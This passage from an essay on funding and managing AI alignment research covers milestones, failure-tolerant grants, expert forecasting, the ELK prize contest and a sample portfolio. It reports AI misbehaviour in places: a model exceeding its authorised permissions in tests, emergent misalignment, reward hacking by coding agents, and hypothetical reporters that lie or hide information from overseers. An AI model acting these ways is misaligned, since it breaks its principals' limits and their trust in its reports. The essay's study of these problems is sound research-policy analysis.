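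The structure of the argument can also help a funder to choose between projects. Suppose the chances that the four claims are true are 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17

A project that raises the probability of the second claim from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the combined probability from 0.17 to 0.34, while one that makes the first claim certain raises it only to 0.19. The weakest claim is usually the best place to spend money, although it may be the hardest to turn into a milestone. A funder who prefers clear milestones could repeatedly pay to improve claims that are already strong.

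These probabilities are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the sketch is complete. A team could close every listed gap and still have an unsafe system if the argument needs a fifth claim that nobody has noticed. AISI would therefore have to keep revising the sketch, and a project might turn out to have met a milestone that no longer matters. A debate-based sketch also leaves out research that would support a different route to safety. Funders could reduce both risks by paying for several competing sketches and for outsiders to look for missing claims.

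A proof that one of the steps is impossible would be as useful as a proof that it works, because it would stop others from working on it for years. A milestone should therefore require an answer, whether positive or negative. ARIA made a similar allowance when it asked its theorists for dates only for the case where the answer was positive.

### Manso's model of early failure

Economists have studied whether researchers explore more when a funder tolerates failure. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso models a worker who can use a known method, try a new one or do little work. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better. Manso finds that the best way to encourage the worker to try the new method is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward later success.

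A simplified two-year example shows why. An established method has a 50% chance of success each year. A new method has a 36% chance of being sound. It always succeeds if it is sound and always fails if it isn't. A team that tries the new method learns after one year whether it is sound, and can return to the established method if it failed. The table shows the team's expected payment if the funder pays £1 for each success that counts.

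| Funder's rule | Established method both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for success in either year | £1.00 | £1.04 |
| The same, but stop the project if year one fails | £0.75 | £0.72 |
| Pay only for success in year two | £0.50 | £0.68 |

Under the first rule, the new method succeeds 36% of the time in year one and, in those cases, succeeds again in year two. In the other 64%, the team switches to the established method in year two and succeeds half the time. The expected number of successes is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.04. The second rule removes the 0.32, because a team whose new method fails gets no second year. The established method then has the higher expected total, even though the new one would produce more successes on average if the funder allowed both years.

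The third rule gives the strongest reason to experiment, because a failure in year one costs the team nothing and what it learns helps in year two. But a team that did nothing in the first year and used the established method in the second would also expect £0.50. Experimenting is worth £0.18 more, so it attracts the team only if a year's work costs the team less than that. If the rule tolerated failure but offered no later reward, the team would have no financial reason to work at all.

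Manso also finds that the worker needs job security, timely feedback and a long-term pay plan that the employer will keep to. In the example, the second year affects the team's choice only if the team believes it will happen. By this standard, DSIT's agreement gives weak security, because either side can end it with 30 working days' notice. Schmidt Sciences offers a longer horizon but does not guarantee renewal, though it could still encourage exploration by stating that a well-run negative result in the first year counts as progress.

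Strict rules have an advantage that the example leaves out. If the funder stops after a failure, it can give the second year's money to another team. Stopping is right when the failed team has nothing sensible left to try, even though it discourages risk. The model best suits teams that can use what they learned from the failure.

### What happened at HHMI and NIH

The best-known test of these ideas is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared biomedical scientists on two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, appoints individual researchers for five years, leaves them free to change direction and usually renews them at least once. When it does not renew an appointment, it phases out the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically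 awards shorter grants for defined projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked under NIH-style funding. HHMI had selected people it expected to do well, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared the change in each group's output after appointment. For example, if HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers a year to five, while similar scientists went from two to three, this method would credit HHMI with two extra papers a year.

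HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Their research topics changed more, which suggests they were exploring and not simply producing more of the same work.

The figures allow a rough check on whether HHMI scientists took bigger risks. Their total output rose by a factor of 1.39, their poorly cited papers by 1.35 and their top papers by 1.96. The share of poorly cited papers therefore hardly changed, while the share of top papers rose by about 40% (1.96 / 1.39 ≈ 1.41). These results suggest that HHMI scientists had more failures mainly because they published more, while their chances of a major success improved considerably. The comparison is approximate because the factors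 come from separate estimates, each with its own uncertainty.

The study cannot show which part of HHMI's approach explains the difference in outcomes. HHMI investigators received long funding, freedom, prestige and generous support together, and any of these may have helped. Weighting also cannot correct for qualities that the selectors saw in an interview but that do not appear in a publication record. The study used citations as a proxy for scientific value, but they measure the attention a paper receives, which is only part of that value.

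It has further limits when applied to alignment research. HHMI chose established scientists with long records, whereas alignment funders often support newcomers with little record to judge. The Alignment Project recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, far less than HHMI's five years. A five-year appointment in alignment would also span several generations of AI models, and general progress could overtake the work before the first review. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award for a similar reason. HHMI's terms would probably suit interpretability theory, which depends less on any single model, better than work to improve a benchmark score.

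HHMI reviewed its investigators and declined to renew some of them. The study therefore supports giving carefully chosen researchers longer horizons and more tolerance, but it doesn't support grants without review.

### Goals that companies set themselves

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, scale up its work with large amounts of computing power, and train deliberately misaligned models to test the methods.

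The goal had a date but no measure or threshold. In a note to the announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety community. That is a reasonable standard for a problem nobody knows how to score, but the community has no agreed way to decide whether the problem has been solved. The announcement also set no interim results that would have shown, after a year or two, whether the team was on course.

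The team produced at least one influential measure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 0-to-1 score that Anthropic's automated researchers later raised to 0.97. But in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20%.

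The team had not missed any technical milestone, since the deadline was July 2027. If these accounts are right, OpenAI failed to supply the promised resources, which are much easier to measure than alignment. A quarterly figure for the computing power the team had received would have revealed the shortfall while there was still time to correct it. Companies that set their own research goals should therefore also publish what they promised to spend on them and what they actually spent. The only visible consequence was damage to the reputation of OpenAI, which faced no contractual penalty of the kind that DSIT can impose on a grantee.

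OpenAI's later goals for automated researchers are more specific. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might completely fail to meet these goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

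Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, because an intern also needs supervision, but it shows how much the wording affects whether a milestone is met. A company that defines the goal, builds the system and grades the result can meet its own standard without persuading anyone else. Results on a sealed set of research tasks held by an outside group would be more convincing.

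Missing the goal of building a system that speeds up AI research would have had little direct effect on OpenAI, beyond embarrassment and perhaps a less favourable view from investors. But the company had a strong commercial reason to reach it, because such a system would also speed up product development. Superalignment had no comparable commercial reason behind it. Two goals at one company cannot establish a pattern, but a self-imposed safety goal probably needs a protected budget more than a capability goal does.

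Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a conventional set of milestones. It is part of the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages dangerous capabilities. This version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic publishes the roadmap's goals and their outcomes, grades them itself and can withdraw them, as it did with its goal on Claude's Constitution.

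Earlier versions of the policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Missing a roadmap goal therefore does not by itself stop any training or release, though the miss becomes public.

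Honest reporting is easier when missing a goal has weaker consequences. If a miss would halt the company's main business, the staff who grade the goal face enormous pressure to find that the company has met it, and those who write the next goal have a reason to make it easy. But without such a penalty, a company can miss a goal repeatedly and lose little, especially when outsiders cannot examine the evidence. An outside grader would reduce the pressure on staff without removing the consequence, and would help just as much with Anthropic's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027.

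### Stopping a product and stopping a project

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI ran the tests, made the go/no-go decision on the product, and bore the cost of the delay.

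The same kind of decision on a research project should usually tolerate much more doubt. Suppose that delaying a product costs £50m and that releasing a badly behaved one would cause £1bn of harm. Delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of such harm is above

50 / 1,000 = 5%

Now suppose that another year of a research project costs £1m and that success would be worth £100m. Continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above

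1 / 100 = 1%

On these invented figures, a company that is 90% sure its model is safe should therefore hold the release, while a funder who is 90% sure that a project will fail should keep paying for it. The thresholds often differ in this way because a bad release can harm many people who had no part in the decision, and a failed project mostly wastes its own budget. A funder with a limited budget also has to compare the project with others that could use the £1m, so the real threshold for continuing will often be higher than 1%.

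A failed test is also stronger evidence against releasing a model than against funding a research method. A model that exceeds its permissions in a realistic test has shown that it can do so, which is strong evidence against releasing that version. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence for release, because any finite set of tests can miss failures. When an interpretability method fails one test, the test may have been unsuitable or the method may need another year of work. Developers can also retrain a model and test it again, whereas a research team that loses its funding may disperse and be hard to reassemble.

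A funder who copied the product rule could punish the wrong people. The result that delayed Astra was bad news about the model, but the testers had done their job by finding the problem. If their budget had depended on the model passing, they would have had a reason to choose easier tests. A continuing problem with models that exceed their permissions is also a reason to spend more on alignment research, even though existing research has not solved it. The funder should ask whether a particular approach still has a reasonable chance of helping, which can't be determined from the model's failure alone.

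OpenAI's decision is fairly credible because it went against the company's commercial interest. But outsiders cannot tell how consistently the company applies such a standard, because a shelved release attracts attention and a model that barely passes usually does not. They could compare results against the release criteria if OpenAI published the criteria before testing and the results for models that passed.

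## What the programme manager must judge when no milestone fits

A milestone can prompt a decision, but someone still has to choose the milestone, interpret the result and decide what happens to the project. At agencies like ARIA and DARPA, that person is the programme manager. Managers have the least to judge when a team is trying to improve an agreed score, and the most when people can check the work only by arguing about it.

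### Three kinds of alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The essay is about when people could trust AI systems to do alignment research, but the division works for human teams too.

He calls the easiest kind "number-go-up" research, because evaluators mainly ask whether a precise measure has improved. Reducing a model's rate of reward hacking is an alignment example. Here the manager can rely mostly on a milestone, using judgement to choose the measure and check that a better score reflects a real improvement.

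In what Carlsmith calls normal science, evaluators ask whether an experiment was well run, whether the explanation fits the data and what it predicts. He puts much of alignment research in this category, including a 2025 experiment which found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more generally. A milestone can require a team to run an experiment with proper controls and have another group repeat it, but a funder could hardly have set that finding as a target before anyone suspected the effect. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging such work, because people have a good record of it in physics and biology, and AI researchers can run experiments quickly and look inside the systems they study.

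Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can check when someone needs to evaluate it, such as describing how a future AI system might become dangerous or proposing a training method for systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work than research that can be checked, as persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics suggests. A milestone can require that a paper be finished by a certain date, but not that it be correct.

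A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that conceptual progress is also essential to normal science. Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research partly answers this, since it depends on how people check the work and not on the thinking that produced it. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, because others could test its predictions. The objection still matters to a manager, because a well-run experiment on "deception" can rest on a poor definition of deception.

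Conceptual research can also become testable. Proposals for supervising very capable AI systems began as arguments, and researchers can now test some of them on real models. A manager who funds conceptual work should therefore ask regularly whether a test has become possible.

### A theory contest with no experiment to settle it

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, invited the public to work on a conceptual problem called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The aim, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, is to train a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

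The standard example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, uses the first system's internal state to answer questions about the vault. One possible reporter translates what the system knows, while another works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers match whenever the camera is reliable, so ordinary training examples do not distinguish them. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the translating reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the other answers that it is safe. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the translating reporter.

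The organisers wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so a successful trial on today's models would not have been enough. They tested each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which it would fail. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample they had already listed.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with a task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. The organisers replied that a reporter could give false answers and hide useful information in its choice of words. They thought this would always be possible, so proposals with this weakness received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

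Stronger versions limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent. The organisers then described a reporter that hides information in claims people cannot check, such as those about the far side of the moon. They admitted that this extreme case was easy to fix, but argued that less obvious ones would remain. Because this counterexample needed an extra assumption they considered substantial, the stronger proposals won prizes of at least $5,000.

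The size of an award could depend on whether an assumption was "substantial", and only people who understood the problem could judge that. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

The contest looks quite good as a milestone because it had a stated criterion, a deadline and a tester, but an entrant could meet the criterion without solving the problem. Prizes went to 32 of the 197 proposals, yet the organisers' write-up gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the entries.

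A manager would have to decide whether forcing critics to use less plausible counterexamples counts as progress. Each round may rule out more ways to fail, but critics may always be able to find another counterexample. The organisers also reported that most entries used approaches they had already considered, which could mean that the organisers had explored the problem thoroughly or that everyone was thinking about it in the same way.

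### Six decisions for the manager

A manager faces several decisions in every kind of research that are harder in conceptual work. The first is which problem matters. Suppose £1m could pay for either a project to halve the success rate of jailbreaks or one to study how a model might hide its intentions from people monitoring it. The jailbreak project will have better milestones, but the other may address a greater danger. A manager can ask which claim in a safety case each project would support, but people who expect different dangers will disagree about which claims are weakest. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual alignment research is almost the only kind that matters and others think it is almost irrelevant, so a manager who divides a budget between conceptual and other research is taking a side.

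Once a project is running, the manager has to decide whether its proxy still tracks the goal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. It finds that a single misalignment rate captures the overall scale of the problem reasonably well, but that models with similar rates can behave very differently. Suppose a programme tests for five kinds of misbehaviour equally often. The model flatters users in 10% of trials, deceives them in 2%, and shows the other three kinds in 3%, 3% and 2%, for an average of 4%. If flattery then falls to 2% and deception rises to 10%, the average is still 4%, but the model is probably more dangerous.

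A milestone that has been met also needs checking. A team might promise to show that malicious training data misaligns a model, with a misalignment rate above 4% as the threshold. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports training models on two harmless datasets. One expressed unusual aesthetic preferences and the other a taste for things such as toilet humour. Each model gave 1,200 answers to eight questions, and an AI judge scored them. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) were misaligned for the aesthetic data and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) for the other, both above the threshold. Earlier research had found 4.01% after training on explicitly misaligned code.

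Harmless data would therefore have met the team's threshold. The paper concludes that harmless training can itself cause emergent misalignment, but the judge may instead sometimes mislabel strange answers as misaligned. Either way, meeting the milestone would not show that malice in the data caused the result. After seeing this study, a manager can require a control with harmless data, but cannot list in advance every control that a surprising result might need.

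When a project finds no effect, the manager has to decide whether the null result is evidence about the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing what a model reads about AI early in its training protects it from emergent misalignment, and found that it did not. Four models, trained on different mixtures of text, all became misaligned after further training on each of three harmful datasets. Some of the models had behaved much better than others before the harmful training, so the early training had made a difference. A separate set of tests also showed a large rise in misalignment after the harmful training, so those tests could detect the problem. This null result is far more informative than a failed run on one small model with an unvalidated tool.

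A short calculation shows how much the quality of the experiment matters. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a method works, and that a method which does not work always gives a null result. If the experiment would detect a working method 80% of the time, the chance that the method works after a null result is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the experiment would detect a working method only 20% of the time, the chance that the method works is still about 26% after a negative result. The manager might reasonably stop the work after a negative result from the first experiment, but pay for a better experiment after one from the second. But the detection rate is usually an estimate, and a team whose method has just failed has a reason to claim that the experiment was weak.

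Sometimes the threshold should change. Suppose an interpretability tool has to beat chat-based auditing by 10 percentage points, and in month 8 a new AI auditor raises the chat-based score from 36% to 50%. Keeping the old target of 46% would credit the team with someone else's progress. The manager should keep the 10-point margin, move the target to 60%, and let the team use the new auditor too. The manager should not lower the margin to 6 points because the team has reached 6. To check a proposed change, the manager can ask whether it would still be made if the team were comfortably ahead, preferably putting the question to someone who has not seen the scores.

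The hardest decision is often when to stop. A project can deserve to end because it is failing or because its result will soon arrive without it, which was ARIA's reason for cancelling its machine-learning award. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success, but there is a 90% chance that general AI progress will solve the same problem in time. Project B has a 15% chance of success and only a 20% chance that someone else will solve its problem. If these chances are independent and the problems equally important, the chance that each project makes the difference is

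A: 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%

B: 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%

B is the better use of money, although A will probably meet its milestones and B will probably miss them. All four inputs are the manager's own estimates.

### How good expert judgement is

The evidence on such estimates is not very encouraging. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 researchers to predict which of two published methods had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The methods covered five topics, including alignment. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

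This result is less damning than it sounds, partly because the pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of a larger test and each person spent only about nine minutes on a prediction. With 45 pairs, the experts' true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. A manager also knows the team, can ask questions and has months to decide. Still, the experts had chosen research as a career and were judging ideas in their own areas, so a manager should not assume that expertise alone makes a forecast reliable.

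Agreement among experts is no guarantee either. On average, each researcher agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, about six percentage points more than chance. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to make the majority. Wen and colleagues compare their figure with the 75.8% agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, but that figure should also be compared with chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

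The study also reports that the best researcher on each topic scored 60.0%. It identified those people from their scores on the same pairs, so luck contributed. If five people each tossed a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest would typically get about 69% right. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that a funder could identify a few people with reliably better judgement.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asks its grant investigators to write down predictions, such as a 70% chance that a team will reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false, covering all the funder's causes, including vaccine trials and farm-animal welfare.

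He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, so the score breaks down roughly as

0.217 ≈ 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

The 0.250 is the score for always saying 50%. The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is small, so events that staff gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The 0.037 is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would earn about the same credit by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69% of events happening in one and 31% in the other. Forecasts that separate events this well are useful across a large portfolio, but they are a weak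 basis for ending any one project.

Prieto also found that events staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though this finding rests on just eight predictions. A larger weakness is that staff usually scored their own forecasts, and he warns that they may have been unconsciously generous. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more careful ones might do better.

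Some forecasting error is unavoidable, because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the research judgement of AI systems, reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting points. The variation between reruns alone produced a prediction error of at least about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. A manager should therefore expect to be surprised sometimes, even by a well-understood project.

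### Whether alignment suits the ARPA model

In a 2019 journal article, Azoulay and colleagues describe giving one person so much authority as a central feature of the ARPA model. Programme directors design programmes, choose projects and actively manage them within a flexible organisation. The paper suggests that this suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves" within an inefficient innovation system. An S-curve describes a technology whose performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. An innovation system is inefficient if it leaves promising ideas without money or users. The paper proposes these conditions without testing them in a controlled comparison.

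Alignment research clearly has a mission, but a DARPA mission often ends with something a customer can try, such as a helicopter that resists hacking. Nobody can yet try an aligned superintelligent system. The mission condition therefore holds better for tools people can use now, such as methods for auditing models, than for theory about future systems.

Interpretability tools also seem to be on the early part of an S-curve, with many competing approaches and unreliable results. Training models to improve on public alignment benchmarks may already have passed that stage, since AI agents can now make large gains in days. It's hard to say whether conceptual work follows an S-curve, because researchers don't agree on how to measure its progress.

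The inefficiency condition depends on who would otherwise pay for the research. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI work, because they need that evaluation to automate profitable tasks. Public money probably adds less there than in work companies have little reason to fund, such as independent checks on their models.

The conditions favour the ARPA model for interpretability tools and independent testing. The model suits scored training work less well as that work matures, and it suits theory least, even though theory needs the most judgement. Long appointments for individual researchers, like those HHMI offers, may suit theory better than a director who steers the work every quarter.

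### The case against discretion

One objection is that persuasive grantees can win over a manager. Wen and colleagues found that researchers were often misled when the more mathematically complex of two ideas was the one that did not work. The same bias could favour a theory team. A manager who speaks to a team every month may also start to see its success as their own.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. Carlsmith, for example, was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. Such moves are normal and often useful, but they mean a funder's staff may assess past or future colleagues. Some companies also both fund and do research, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which belong to the coalition behind the UK's Alignment Project.

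Experts can also share a blind spot. In a field where many people learned from the same essays and a few research groups, five reviewers may all give much the same opinion. Averaging their scores reduces individual mistakes but not shared ones.

Finally, outsiders often cannot audit a decision that rests on a manager's judgement. A rejected team can check whether it scored 68% against a threshold of 70%, but neither the team nor whoever oversees the budget can check a manager's feeling that the approach was no longer promising. A manager with a record of poor decisions can always say that each was a reasonable bet.

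Defenders of discretion have a good argument against relying on milestones instead. Someone has to choose the measure and the threshold, so a strict milestone moves the judgement to an earlier date, when people know less. Discretion also lets a funder react quickly. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple praised the agency for backing its directors to change direction before they have the full picture. Committees are not an obvious improvement either, since the majority votes in the forecasting study did no better than chance.

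Managers can also leave a record, as ARPA-E's do with their quarterly ratings. The objection about shared blind spots is the hardest to answer, because carefully recording a mistaken opinion does not correct it, and consulting more experts from the same field may only make the opinion look stronger.

### Ways to discipline judgement

Written predictions are the easiest safeguard. Before each result, the manager writes down the probability that the team will meet the milestone and what they would conclude from a hit or a miss. This makes it harder to claim afterwards that a failure was expected. Prieto's figures show that a funder can do this at scale and learn from it, but not that it improved any grants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also collected 660 forecasts its staff made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. It judged its score reasonable but thought the exercise needed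 much more work to be useful. A manager with only a dozen projects will learn slowly, so managers should pool their forecasts and have someone else score them.

Stopping rules agreed at the start reduce the temptation to give a struggling project one more quarter. A rule might end a project that has twice failed to beat its baseline unless a second person approves an exception. It also prompts a discussion of stopping, which at ARIA happened only because a colleague raised it. A rigid rule can end a project just as its researchers find out what was wrong, so the rule should allow exceptions and make them visible.

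Reviewers paid to disagree can help with capture and, if they come from elsewhere, with shared blind spots. The best evidence on paying for disagreement comes from how Wen and colleagues checked their own data. Students earned $5 for each example they verified, but if another student found a mistake in it, $3 of that went to the finder. The error rate fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of checking. But these students could look up the right answer in a published paper, whereas in conceptual work someone would first have to judge whether an objection was sound.

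ARIA's reviewers have a more limited role, since they score proposals but cannot veto them. Under ARIA's (2024) selection process, at least three experts besides the Programme Director assess each full proposal, and at least two of them come from outside the agency. The director proposes a portfolio, defends it at a formal meeting, and needs the chief executive's approval. A director with a conflict of interest cannot see the proposal, and another director evaluates it instead. This is a sensible check on choosing projects, but it does not cover later decisions to change or stop a project, when the director is likely to be more attached to it.

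An AI forecaster could be another source of disagreement. The fine-tuned system that Wen and colleagues built scored 64.4% on the pairs where the experts scored 48.9%, and 77% on the full test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar 77.1% from a much smaller model. Both learned from benchmark results, so they are likely to help with research that aims to raise benchmark scores and unlikely to help much with theory. If a funder relied on such a system, applicants would learn to write proposals that it rates highly.

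Fixed terms limit how long one manager's opinions can shape a programme. DARPA's managers typically serve for only a few years. A successor has less reason to defend old choices, but also knows less about why a project looked promising. The effect of fixed terms is hard to isolate because agencies that use them also tend to give managers unusual authority.

Publishing the reasons for a decision lets outsiders examine it and sometimes correct it. The Long-Term Future Fund does this for some grants, and the Alignment Research Center published the counterexamples behind its awards so that losing entrants could dispute them. A public explanation may be less frank than a private one, especially about a named researcher. A funder can get much of the benefit by publishing its reasons for choosing problems and changing direction, while keeping comments on individuals in an internal record open to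 an outside auditor.

### A portfolio of three projects

Suppose a manager has £2m for three projects, which between them cover interpretability, alignment training and theory. The manager and the teams agree on the following at the start:

| Project | Fixed in the milestone | Left to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, £1m: a tool for finding hidden behaviours | At month 12, an auditor with the tool succeeds at least 7 percentage points more often than with the best method that does not use interpretability. Outsiders plant the behaviours and grade the answers. | Whether planted behaviours are a good enough proxy, and whether a miss reflects on the tool |
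| Training, £600,000: reducing reward hacking by coding agents | At month 12, the rate on sealed tasks falls from 10% to 2%, with no more than 1 point of extra refusals. AI agents get one week on the same problem as a baseline. | Whether the model cheats less or hides it better, and whether the problem still needs a human team |
| Theory, £400,000: a training method for honest answers | At month 12, the team submits an argument that its method works, or that no such method can. Two paid critics look for counterexamples. | Whether the assumptions are plausible, and whether a second year is worthwhile |

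The 7-point margin for the interpretability project is based on the best existing method succeeding in 58% of audits, as in AuditBench, and the outsiders running 290 independent audits with each method. A tool no better than the existing method would then pass less than 5% of the time, while one that is truly 10 points better would pass about three times in four.

The theory project has only an activity milestone, and the manager chooses its critics from different research traditions to reduce the risk that they share a blind spot. Before any results arrive, the manager writes down a 40% chance that the interpretability tool will pass, a 70% chance that the training project will, and a 15% chance that the theory will survive both critics.

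In month 12, the training team cuts reward hacking to 1.5% and meets its milestone. But the AI agents reached 1.8% in a week. The manager publishes the method and does not renew the project, because another year would probably achieve little that the agents could not.

The interpretability tool leads by only 5 points, short of its 7-point target. With this many audits, its true effect could be anything from about −3 to +13 points. According to the transcripts, the auditor also ignored the tool in a third of the runs. The manager decides that the result reflects how the auditor used the tool more than the tool itself. The team gets six more months, with new sealed models and the same target, and the agreed stopping rule allows no further extension.

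The theory team submits an argument that depends on one new assumption. A critic describes a system that would be a counterexample, and the team replies that no real training process would produce it. No experiment available in month 12 can settle this. The manager reads both sides, thinks the team is probably right, and pays for a second year on the condition that the project ends if the argument needs another assumption of this kind. Another manager could reasonably stop the project now, and the published reasons would show them which assumption they disagreed about.
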